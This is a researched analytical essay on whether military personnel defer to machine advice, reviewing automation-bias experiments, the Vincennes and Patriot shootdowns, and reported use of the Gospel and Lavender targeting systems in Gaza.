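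A more modest use would be to have a model draft the competing explanations that the advisory board wanted in 1984, including the unwelcome ones. Someone would still have to judge how likely each explanation was, and there have been too few nuclear crises to test whether a model's probabilities are accurate.

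## Do people defer to the machine in experiments?

To study reliance on machine advice, researchers ask people to make a judgement, show them a recommendation and record what they decide. The results seem to conflict, largely because the researchers gave people different tasks and measured different things. In one pair of experiments, when a robot disagreed at random with participants' decisions about whether to kill, they reversed those decisions most of the time. In another pair, Israeli military personnel approved fewer strikes when the intelligence came from software than when it came from human officers.

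### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's, based on features such as the shape of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. In each of the ten test rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

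After most answers, a "team member" offered advice, and participants could change their answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and their original answer stood.

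Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice, but the advice contradicted them in only about half of those rounds, because it was right half the time whatever they had answered. If they rarely changed an answer that the advice had confirmed, they deferred in nearly half of the disagreements.

Participants treated human and machine advisers much alike. A well-tested human persuaded them slightly more often than a well-tested algorithm, but among advisers still in testing, the algorithm persuaded them more often. How often participants switched was also related to their background in AI, which the researchers measured by knowledge, familiarity and experience. After advice from the algorithm, people with the least background had a 20% chance of switching. The chance rose to 25% for people with more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude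 that novices tend towards algorithm aversion, people with a little knowledge towards automation bias, and experts towards better judgement.

The switching rate alone can't establish this, because half the advice was right and people who took it improved their answers. Horowitz and Kahn also found that, among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background made better use of the algorithm's corrections, and their accuracy rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. But the sample included few experts, with only 25 of the 9,016 respondents getting full marks on both quiz questions about AI.

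Many participants also had little skill at the task. On average they identified 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. A participant who was guessing and switched answers on an adviser's recommendation was not ignoring what they had seen. People who got all five practice aircraft right switched after 18% of the algorithm's recommendations, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

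### Cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to identify it.

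| Response to the algorithm's advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on its advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| The same, as an adjusted rate | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

The adjusted rates are twice as high mainly because they have a different denominator. The totals of 516 and 1,592 match the number of easier rounds in which the algorithm gave advice, right or wrong. The adjusted rates count only the rounds with wrong advice, and also allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. If half the advice in each total was wrong, the unadjusted rates would be 20 out of 258 (7.8%) and 143 out of 796 (18%), close to the adjusted ones. A commander would care more about these higher rates, since they measure how often people followed the software when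 it was wrong, which the cadets did about one time in twelve.

The difference between the groups may be larger than it looks. Only someone who starts with the right answer can switch to a wrong one. The civilians probably had fewer chances to make this mistake, because they got 52% of the practice aircraft right, compared with 77% for the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues use the term "algorithm aversion" for a failure to switch answers after correct advice, and conclude that both groups were more prone to it than to automation bias. The number of rounds makes this conclusion doubtful. If the algorithm gave the civilians correct advice in about 796 rounds, 718 refusals would mean that they rejected 90% of it. More likely, the 718 include rounds in which participants had already given the right answer and kept it after the algorithm confirmed it. The paper describes an analysis limited to rounds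 in which the advice contradicted the participant, but its totals show about twice as many of these rounds as there should have been.

Even in a real disagreement, people can keep their original answer without distrusting the machine. A cadet who has checked the wing tips against the guide may think highly of the algorithm and still be more confident in what she saw. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer.

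The researchers suggest that West Point's training, including its teaching on AI, may explain why cadets followed wrong advice less often, but they don't claim to have proved it. Their analysis gives little support to the AI teaching as an explanation, because background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once they had accounted for which group a person belonged to. Cadets also differ from civilians in that the academy selected them and they have different motives for taking a military task seriously.

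Another problem is that the civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI had changed little. The point about aircraft is fair, but young people gained a lot of experience with AI tools in those three years, and Horowitz and Kahn had found that such experience affects reliance. A new civilian sample, surveyed at the same time as the cadets, would remove the doubt.

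Cadets switched nearly twice as often for advisers described as extensively tested as for those described as still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between them. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to the descriptions, but the well-tested advisers were right no more often than the others. The experiment therefore shows that cadets pay attention to claims about testing, which a manufacturer can also make, but it doesn't show whether they can tell a good system from a bad one by using it.

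### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

In *Black Box Warfare*, Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky (2026) built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The researchers varied whether the intelligence about a possible strike came from software or from intelligence officers, and measured participants' willingness to approve the strike.

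In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants were less willing to approve strikes when the information came from software, especially if they expected high civilian harm. This difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He says the team found no evidence of automation bias, and he criticises legal scholars for assuming that officers will approve whatever a machine recommends. He also cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

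This experiment tested more military personnel than any other described here, and its result seriously challenges the idea that soldiers automatically defer to software. The abstract calls the result "algorithmic aversion", which implies that participants were wrong to hold back. But the experiment measured how often they approved strikes, and neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's account mentions a correct answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that participants approved 60 of 100 strikes when the information came from a human and 50 when it came from software. Holding back on those ten strikes would have hurt the military effort if the targets were rocket stores, but saved lives if they were food wholesalers. Extra caution about software when many civilians are nearby may also be reasonable, since an officer who thinks the software is more likely to be wrong will expect its mistakes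 there to kill more people.

A low approval rate doesn't rule out automation bias. Someone could reject half of the software's recommendations and still approve every mistaken one. Researchers would have to include mistaken recommendations and see whether participants noticed them to test for this bias.

It is also unclear why the fuller information closed the gap. Participants may have used the details to check the recommendation, or the details may have made it look better supported. According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security, the second experiment supplied the details as three pieces of source data. If so, the evidence comes partly from comparing two experiments, whose participants may have differed in other ways. A stronger test would choose at random which participants receive the details, and make some of the details contradict the recommendation.

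Personnel may behave differently when they know that someone is studying them. A soldier with one scenario to consider and a researcher interested in the answer has good reason to think about it, whereas press reports describe very short reviews in Gaza.

### A robot that disagrees at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found far more deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They told participants that the task simulated a drone operation and that mistakes could lead to the deaths of children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking each as enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian.

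After participants answered, a robot gave its opinion. It had introduced itself as fallible, but they didn't know that its opinions were random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers ran the experiment in a laboratory with 135 people and online with another 423.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
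| Changed identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or withdraw when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot agreed with participants in half the rounds, and in those rounds they nearly always kept their answer. Averaged over all rounds, accuracy in the laboratory would have fallen from about 72% to 63%, still a large drop for advice that contained no information.

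Were the participants foolish to listen? Suppose that a person is right with probability *p* and an adviser with probability *q*, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the person is right with probability

*p*(1 − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)).

When a person and an adviser disagree, the person is more likely to be right if *p* is larger than *q*, so people should change their answer only if they think the adviser is more accurate than they are. With *p* at 0.72 and a robot that guessed, participants who kept their answers when it disagreed would have been right 72% of the time. If the robot had been 90% accurate, they would have been right only 22% of the time and should have switched.

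Participants wrongly thought the robot was good at the task. In the online experiment they rated its ability well above their own, and in both experiments those who thought it more intelligent changed their answers more often. They had little chance to learn otherwise, because nobody told them whether they or the robot had been right. Counting how often the robot agreed with them would hardly have helped, because a participant who was right 72% of the time would agree with a 90% accurate robot in about eight of the 12 rounds, and with one that guessed in about six.

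Holbrook and colleagues also tested whether the robot's appearance mattered. People deferred as much to a robot on a screen as to one in the room. They changed 67.9% of the answers that a talking, humanlike robot disagreed with, and 65.1% of those that a plain machine disagreed with in text. Since the difference was small, the result may well apply to ordinary software. But the experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so they don't show that people trusted a machine more than they would have trusted a person.

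### What officers say they trust, and what cadets do

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of how far senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges trusted AI in an imaginary war. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new military technology that used AI. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's precision, its purpose and the number of civilians killed. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1.

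Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, and trust fell to 0.47 when the toll was highest. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, no matter how good it was.

Lushenko argues that the results contradict claims that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. The results do show that senior officers have discriminating opinions about AI. But nobody in the survey received a recommendation or had to decide whether to follow it, and people with cautious opinions can still accept bad advice when they are busy. Before giving their ratings, the officers also read how many civilians had died, whereas an officer approving a real strike has only an estimate.

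In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) recorded how 62 US military cadets responded to advice from an assistant they had worked with for three months. The assistant, a robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21, helped them check targets and analyse threats in a simulated command centre. The cadets then faced a dilemma with five options, which ranged from saving all the civilians and losing all the soldiers (about 6 million deaths) to saving all the soldiers and losing all the civilians (about 4 million).

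When the assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 49% of the cadets with a robot assistant and 48% of those with a human one changed their choice. The assistant then recommended protecting civilians instead. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice, 28 changed it again, and 16 of the 30 returned to their original choice.

With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points between robot and human. It also had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers because the repeated question suggested they should reconsider. Still, the result matters for proportionality judgments, because it suggests that advice can change how people weigh civilian lives against soldiers' lives as well as what they believe about a target. There are no correct answers to this kind of question that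 could show which cadets deferred too much.

### Why the results differ

Part of the conflict disappears once the comparisons are clear.

| Study | Was there a correct answer? | Did it compare human and machine advisers? | What did it measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn; Kahn and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Changes of answer after advice |
| Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky | None mentioned | Yes | Willingness to approve a strike |
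| Holbrook and colleagues | Yes | No | Changes of answer and of the decision to fire |
| Tossell and colleagues | No | Yes | Changes in a moral choice |
| Lushenko | No | No | Stated trust |

Holbrook and colleagues show that people often follow a machine's advice. The Israeli experiments show that people are more reluctant to act on information from a machine than from a human. Both can be true of the same officer, who might accept most information from software and even more from a trusted colleague.

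Being able to check the advice probably explains much of the remaining difference. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol, and those who followed the advice had been less confident beforehand than those who did not. The cadets at West Point had the aircraft in front of them and a guide to its features, and they seldom accepted wrong advice. An officer who can compare a detection with a clear picture of a tank is in the cadets' position, while one who receives a threat score based on phone records is closer to the position of Holbrook's participants.

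Time pressure makes checking harder, but people also defer without it. Horowitz and Kahn's participants switched their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. That small increase could reflect the shorter time, the hidden features or the order, since the harder rounds always came last. Holbrook's participants could think for as long as they liked, and they still changed most of the answers that the robot disputed. The extra time was of little use to them because they had no further evidence to look at.

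High stakes seem to make people more careful about killing in particular. The Israeli personnel were most wary of software when a strike would harm many civilians. Holbrook's participants were less likely to change their minds after first identifying a target as civilian than after identifying it as an enemy. A machine's advice may therefore sway people against a strike more easily than towards one. This is reassuring where civilians are at risk, but in air defence the same reluctance to fire could let a real missile through. The reluctance also did little to stop participants from following a robot that guessed.

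Experience with a system can make people rely on it more or less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Someone who checks 200 recommendations and finds nothing wrong will probably check the next one less closely. The aircraft experiments had 10 rounds and Holbrook's had 12, and the advice was wrong about half the time. Such short experiments can't show how an officer will treat the first serious mistake after a year of good advice.

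### Do explanations and training help?

Explanations help if they give people something to check. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. For a suspected rocket store, a photograph of lorries and the date of an intercept would be more useful than a statement that the building "matches known patterns of activity".

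Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see a recommendation, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which similar measures reduced overreliance. But their own participants committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and usually changed it when the robot disagreed. Deciding first may record what the person thought, but people also need enough evidence to defend the decision.

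Some of the more encouraging results come from flight simulators. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments in which people made fewer automation-bias errors when they were responsible for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In another experiment, participants did better after instructors told them about automation bias and encouraged them to verify the system. Two-person crews, however, were as prone to the bias as individuals. Requiring a second officer to approve a strike may therefore do little to reduce the bias if both officers read the same screen.

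These findings suggest that training should include practice in catching mistakes as well as general lessons about AI, and that its examples should be accurate. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after its help ended, and carried the bias over to ambiguous cases. A trainee who learns to recognise targets from a faulty classifier could later check its output by hand and agree with its mistakes.

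### Conditions that surveys can't reproduce

Survey participants' mistakes don't kill anyone, and participants don't face an inquiry or a commander asking why a target list is late. Lushenko notes that his survey did not recreate the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition* tested some effects of tiredness in a task where people had to detect undersea threats. When people were alert, automatic cues to possible targets did not improve their performance. When they were tired, their detection with the cues did not get worse, but they became more confident in their false alarms. An officer at the end of a night shift might therefore be more confident about some of the mistaken targets that most need checking.

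Most of these experiments also present one case at a time and ask for a decision. This is a poor way to study errors of omission, in which the software raises no alert and nobody looks. Kahn and colleagues could not measure them, because participants who received no advice had no opportunity to change their answer.

Survey participants also answer alone, while officers work under orders and procedures. Kahn and colleagues point out that a procedure could require staff to rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Someone who followed it would make the same bad decisions as a person with automation bias, even if a test of their individual judgement had found nothing wrong. The researchers suggest studying this through experiments with whole teams.

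## Why did air-defence crews shoot down the wrong aircraft?

Experiments can't reproduce the danger of a real attack, but official inquiries have examined two cases in which American air-defence crews thought they were under attack. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, after its crew misread mostly correct data. In 2003 Patriot missile units shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen, after their software classified both as incoming missiles.

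### Seven minutes aboard USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Its Aegis combat system linked a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. At 10:17 local time Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The crew of Vincennes had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one around 4 July, Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and the year before an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked another American ship, USS Stark.

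The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compares the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. Distances in the table are in nautical miles.

| Local time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles away at 900 feet | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
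| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | Reported a military code and an F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Announced they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Captain held fire |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Began to report that it was descending |
| 10:24 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet, still climbing | Captain turned the firing key |

The military code came from "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which sends a radio query to an aircraft and receives a coded reply. Civil and military aircraft both reply in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The airliner sent only Mode III, yet the ship's identification supervisor saw on his display a Mode II code that intelligence reports linked to Iranian F-14s.

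Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had attributed another aircraft's reply to the airliner. He had selected the airliner as it took off, but the area his equipment was querying stayed near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds instead of moving with the plane. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft parked at the airport could have replied. The supervisor announced an F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large screen.

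One officer jumped up and told the captain, Will Rogers, that the plane might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The crew radioed repeated warnings, but the airliner's pilots were busy with the climb and probably weren't monitoring the distress channel. The warnings also didn't make clear which aircraft they were for.

Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited. From about 15 miles, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was losing altitude. The large screens could not show altitude, which appeared only as a number on smaller console displays. Commander Lustig, the air-warfare officer beside Rogers, had one of these displays in front of him but passed on the reports without looking at it. "I had no reason to doubt them", he later testified. The Pentagon faulted him for not adequately verifying what he told the captain, according to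 the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Rogers was watching the gunboats and dealing with a jammed gun, and had known of the possible threat for under four minutes.

### Why did they think it was diving?

Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit that belief. The petty officer was convinced that he was tracking an F-14 on its way to attack, and such an aircraft might dive. The explanation is plausible, but the experts arrived after the hearings had closed, and no one can test their diagnosis on a single event.

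Fogarty also suggested, more simply, that the petty officer may have called out only the distance, which listeners took for altitude, or may have confused the two numbers himself. The reported rate of descent supports this. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, gave it as 1,000 feet per mile, the rate listeners would have inferred if they heard "eleven, ten, nine" miles as thousands of feet.

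A mix-up of track numbers is another possibility. The ship's computer first gave the airliner the number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number a nearby ship was using. Within a few minutes, 4474 reappeared on the network, attached to a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away that was flying at 448 knots. Anyone who called up the old number would have seen the wrong aircraft. The identification supervisor later remembered the airliner at 445 knots, when it was flying at about 380. However, the computer had dropped the other aircraft by the time most reports of a descent began, and Fogarty found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131.

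Expectation and stress help to explain why nobody corrected the error, whatever caused it. The error also reached the first public account, in which Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour, outside its usual air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared this account with Fogarty's findings that the aircraft had been climbing, at a lower speed and inside the corridor.

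### Did the crew overrule the computer?

Crowe pointed out that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that nobody had ever advertised it as able to. It measured position, speed and altitude and recorded transponder codes, and people supplied the labels. A Mode III code was consistent with an airliner, but Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes followed commercial routes. It is therefore wrong to say, as people sometimes do, that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew overruled it. In 1988, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that sailors had misread the radar data and passed faulty information to Rogers. That account is largely right about altitude, but the misleading Mode II code also appeared on the ship's own equipment.

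Senior officers disagreed about how much the misreading mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been decisive. Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft was still approaching during a gunfight, had not answered warnings, and was low enough to attack even while climbing. A standing order required crews to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy". If Crowe was right, that order and the decision to fight gunboats under a civilian air route contributed more to the deaths than the altitude error.

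All three officers defended Rogers's decision, and Crowe held Iran mainly responsible for starting the gunfight and letting an airliner fly into it. But they were judging their own forces, and the same report records that Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight. Their factual findings are more persuasive than their verdict because the tapes contradicted much of what the crew had said.

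Critics often cite USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* notes that Sides judged the aircraft non-hostile only seconds before Vincennes fired. Some of its sailors had recognised that the aircraft was probably a civilian flight. But the captain of Sides had an easier decision, because the aircraft was going to pass his ship but was flying straight towards Vincennes.

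In *Machine Failing* (2024), Ding examines how the Navy bought and developed its software, and argues that weak ties between the developers and the sailors who would use the system set the crew up to fail. Fogarty's timeline gives this some support. In the last two minutes, one operator pressed the same button about twenty times, but it did not work because a colleague had not completed the authorisation. Fogarty wrote that Aegis "functioned as designed", but the design was itself a problem if it hid the altitude from the captain. After visiting a mock-up, even Crowe recommended showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

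### The Tornado that looked like a missile

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries protected troops from ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. On the night of 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

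According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the software reached that classification by comparing the aircraft's flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answered an IFF query, with stored criteria. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, rather than just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's flight path fitted them as it began its descent. Its IFF did not reply, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not indicate.

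The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and did not focus on recognising false alarms. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But waiting could have killed the crew if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile.

The crew also had little other information to help them check the symbol. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. They lacked information about friendly aircraft in the wider area and the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though having them would not have helped if the power failure had disabled every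 IFF mode.

### A safeguard that failed

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that they left the system in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it, but kept the launchers on standby to prevent firing. Then interference between radars produced a false ballistic-missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the system fired a missile once the launchers were ready. The missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, who, The Register (2004) reported, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

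An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because, in its view, he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, thought this was unfair hindsight. The officer either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The commanders had added a human decision, but the same switch was used both to prepare and to fire.

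Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would rarely be friendly aircraft. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance against using the mode. Confidence grew after Patriot was used against Iraqi missiles in 1991, and Hawley's warnings the following year had no effect. He later concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively and had not prepared crews to supervise it, a job that a general described to Hawley's organisation as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

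The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions about training. It also found that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. It recommended giving operators more control.

Yet the board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage. They also engaged two friendly aircraft, so two of 11 engagements, or 18%, were mistakes. Across 41,000 coalition flights, that is about one mistake per 20,500 flights. The two rates differ so much because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles, the same base-rate problem that affects threat scores.

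### Would more automation or another person have helped?

Advice to trust the computer's altitude reading would have helped the Vincennes crew, but similar advice contributed to the Tornado crew's deaths. A general instruction to rely more, or less, on machines would therefore have made one of the two cases worse.

Removing the machines would not have helped much either. Without Aegis, Rogers would have faced the same gunfight and silent aircraft with less information. Without Patriot, troops would have had less protection from Iraqi missiles. Ding recalls that in 1991 a timing error that had built up in a Patriot's software kept it from stopping a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia.

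Full automation might also have destroyed Flight 655. A system programmed to fire at any approaching "assumed enemy" that ignored warnings would have fired even with perfect altitude data. If the system had also required the aircraft to be descending, it would not have fired on the airliner, but it could have failed to stop an attacker in level flight.

Vincennes already had plenty of people. Rogers's superior on another ship agreed to the engagement, but he had no usable live data link and could not check what the Vincennes crew told him. In the third Patriot incident of 2003, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site.

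Different evidence would have helped the crews more than another approval. Someone on Vincennes needed to check the aircraft's altitude. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed information from outside its own battery and narrower criteria in the software. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that design largely fixes the conditions for good oversight before forces receive a system. That is true of the Vincennes screens and the Patriot criteria. But commanders could still have supplied the missing codes, changed the training and clarified the ambiguous order after the systems were delivered.

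### What carries over to planned strikes

Staff considering an attack on the suspected rocket warehouse usually have hours or days to decide, rather than the minute an air-defence crew might have. They can normally wait for another photograph without risking their own lives. An officer who approves a planned strike without checking the evidence therefore can't usually plead self-defence, which is the best excuse for the air-defence mistakes.

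Other causes of error don't depend on speed. Planners can link an intercepted message to the wrong building, much as the supervisor on the Vincennes linked an identification code to the wrong aircraft. If one analyst writes "rocket store" and four colleagues repeat it, a commander may think there are five sources when there is only one.

Planners also have no instrument that shows whether a man is a fighter or what a closed warehouse contains, whereas an officer on Vincennes could have checked the aircraft's altitude at a glance. The wrong label on Vincennes lasted about four minutes, but one in a target folder can stay there for months, and each new reader is likely to take it as established.

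## What is known about Israel's use of target scoring in Gaza?

Israel built software to compile files on targets much faster than analysts could, and used it in the Gaza war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. The military has described two of the systems, the Gospel and Lavender, in general terms. Most details come from soldiers and officers who spoke anonymously because describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel.

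### What the systems do

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, searches for buildings and sites. In December 2024 The Washington Post described it as a system that draws on hundreds of algorithms to look for tunnels, rockets and other military targets in intercepted messages, satellite pictures and social media. One algorithm learned to find a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for a buried rocket. A former officer said that the tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. If a site passes an analyst's vetting, a senior officer adds it to the "target bank", a list of locations for possible attack.

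Three people familiar with Lavender told the Post that it gives each person a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The score can rise if someone shares a WhatsApp group with a known militant, appears in Hamas files, often changes phone number, or often changes address, as many civilians in a bombarded city also do.

A tool called "Where's Daddy?" reportedly tracked the people Lavender had marked so that the army could bomb them at home. Abraham (2024) revealed both systems in *‘Lavender’*, published by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine. Human Rights Watch (2024) also lists a tool that notifies soldiers when to attack.

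| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The Gospel directs analysts to objects that may have a military use | Official statement |
| The Gospel raised output from 50 new targets a year to 100 a day | Named source: Aviv Kohavi, former chief of staff |
| Lavender is a database that cross-references intelligence on suspected operatives | Official statement |
| Lavender gives people a score | Anonymous sources |
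| "Where's Daddy?" shows when a marked person has come home | Anonymous sources |

The military's description of Lavender doesn't mention a score, but it doesn't rule one out either, since a database can hold scores.

### The allegations of April 2024

Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with these systems during the war. They said that in the first weeks Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without checking why it had chosen each person or examining the raw intelligence. One officer reported normally spending about "20 seconds" on each person before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male. That check would not reveal that Lavender had marked the wrong man, for example because a fighter had given his phone to his brother.

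The officers also said that the army usually attacked the marked men at home, where they were easier to find, often at night and with their families present. According to two of Abraham's sources, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander.

The officers knew that about 10% of Lavender's results were errors. The figure reportedly came from a manual check of several hundred people the system had marked. If so, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were marked in error. But the figure holds only for the threshold and definitions in use at the time of the check. One source said that the army sometimes defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and that the list then included police officers and civil defence workers. The checkers could also have made the same mistakes as the software, for example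 by trusting the same old membership file.

### The military's denial

Israel's military, the IDF (2024), called it "completely false" that the systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them to strike unlawfully. According to its official account, last updated in October 2026, an analyst must independently examine any suggestion from the Gospel, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander then decides whether to attack, after a separate proportionality assessment for each strike. The IDF also says that inclusion in Lavender is never enough on its own to make someone a target.

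Abraham's sources said that people approved the strikes with hardly any checking, so the denial of autonomous targeting addresses a stronger claim than theirs. The requirement for independent examination does contradict them, at least as a description of what should happen. But most of the official account describes what the rules require and forbid, and officers can break rules or commanders can relax them in an emergency. The account gives no figures for how long reviews lasted, although these would directly address the 20-second claim.

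The military also used to describe the Gospel in more ambitious terms. In a press release of 2 November 2023, it credited the system with helping to bomb 12,000 targets. Yossi Sariel, who commanded the signals intelligence unit that developed these systems, had earlier written a book about removing the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. The press release and the book show that senior people wanted faster approvals, though they don't prove that officers skipped checks during the war.

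### What officers told The Washington Post

The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people, some of them named, and obtained documents. Its sources said that reviews took between three minutes and five hours. This may be compatible with what Abraham's source said, because that source was describing a last look before a bombing, while the Post's sources were describing how analysts vetted recommendations. No one has published an average review time.

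The Post's sources also said that before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a prediction from Lavender, and that the army reduced this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people with no corroboration, and another person said that at times analysts had to confirm only that the target was male. The second person accepted that wartime analysts had to do less checking, but added, "The problem was that then they sometimes cut all the work."

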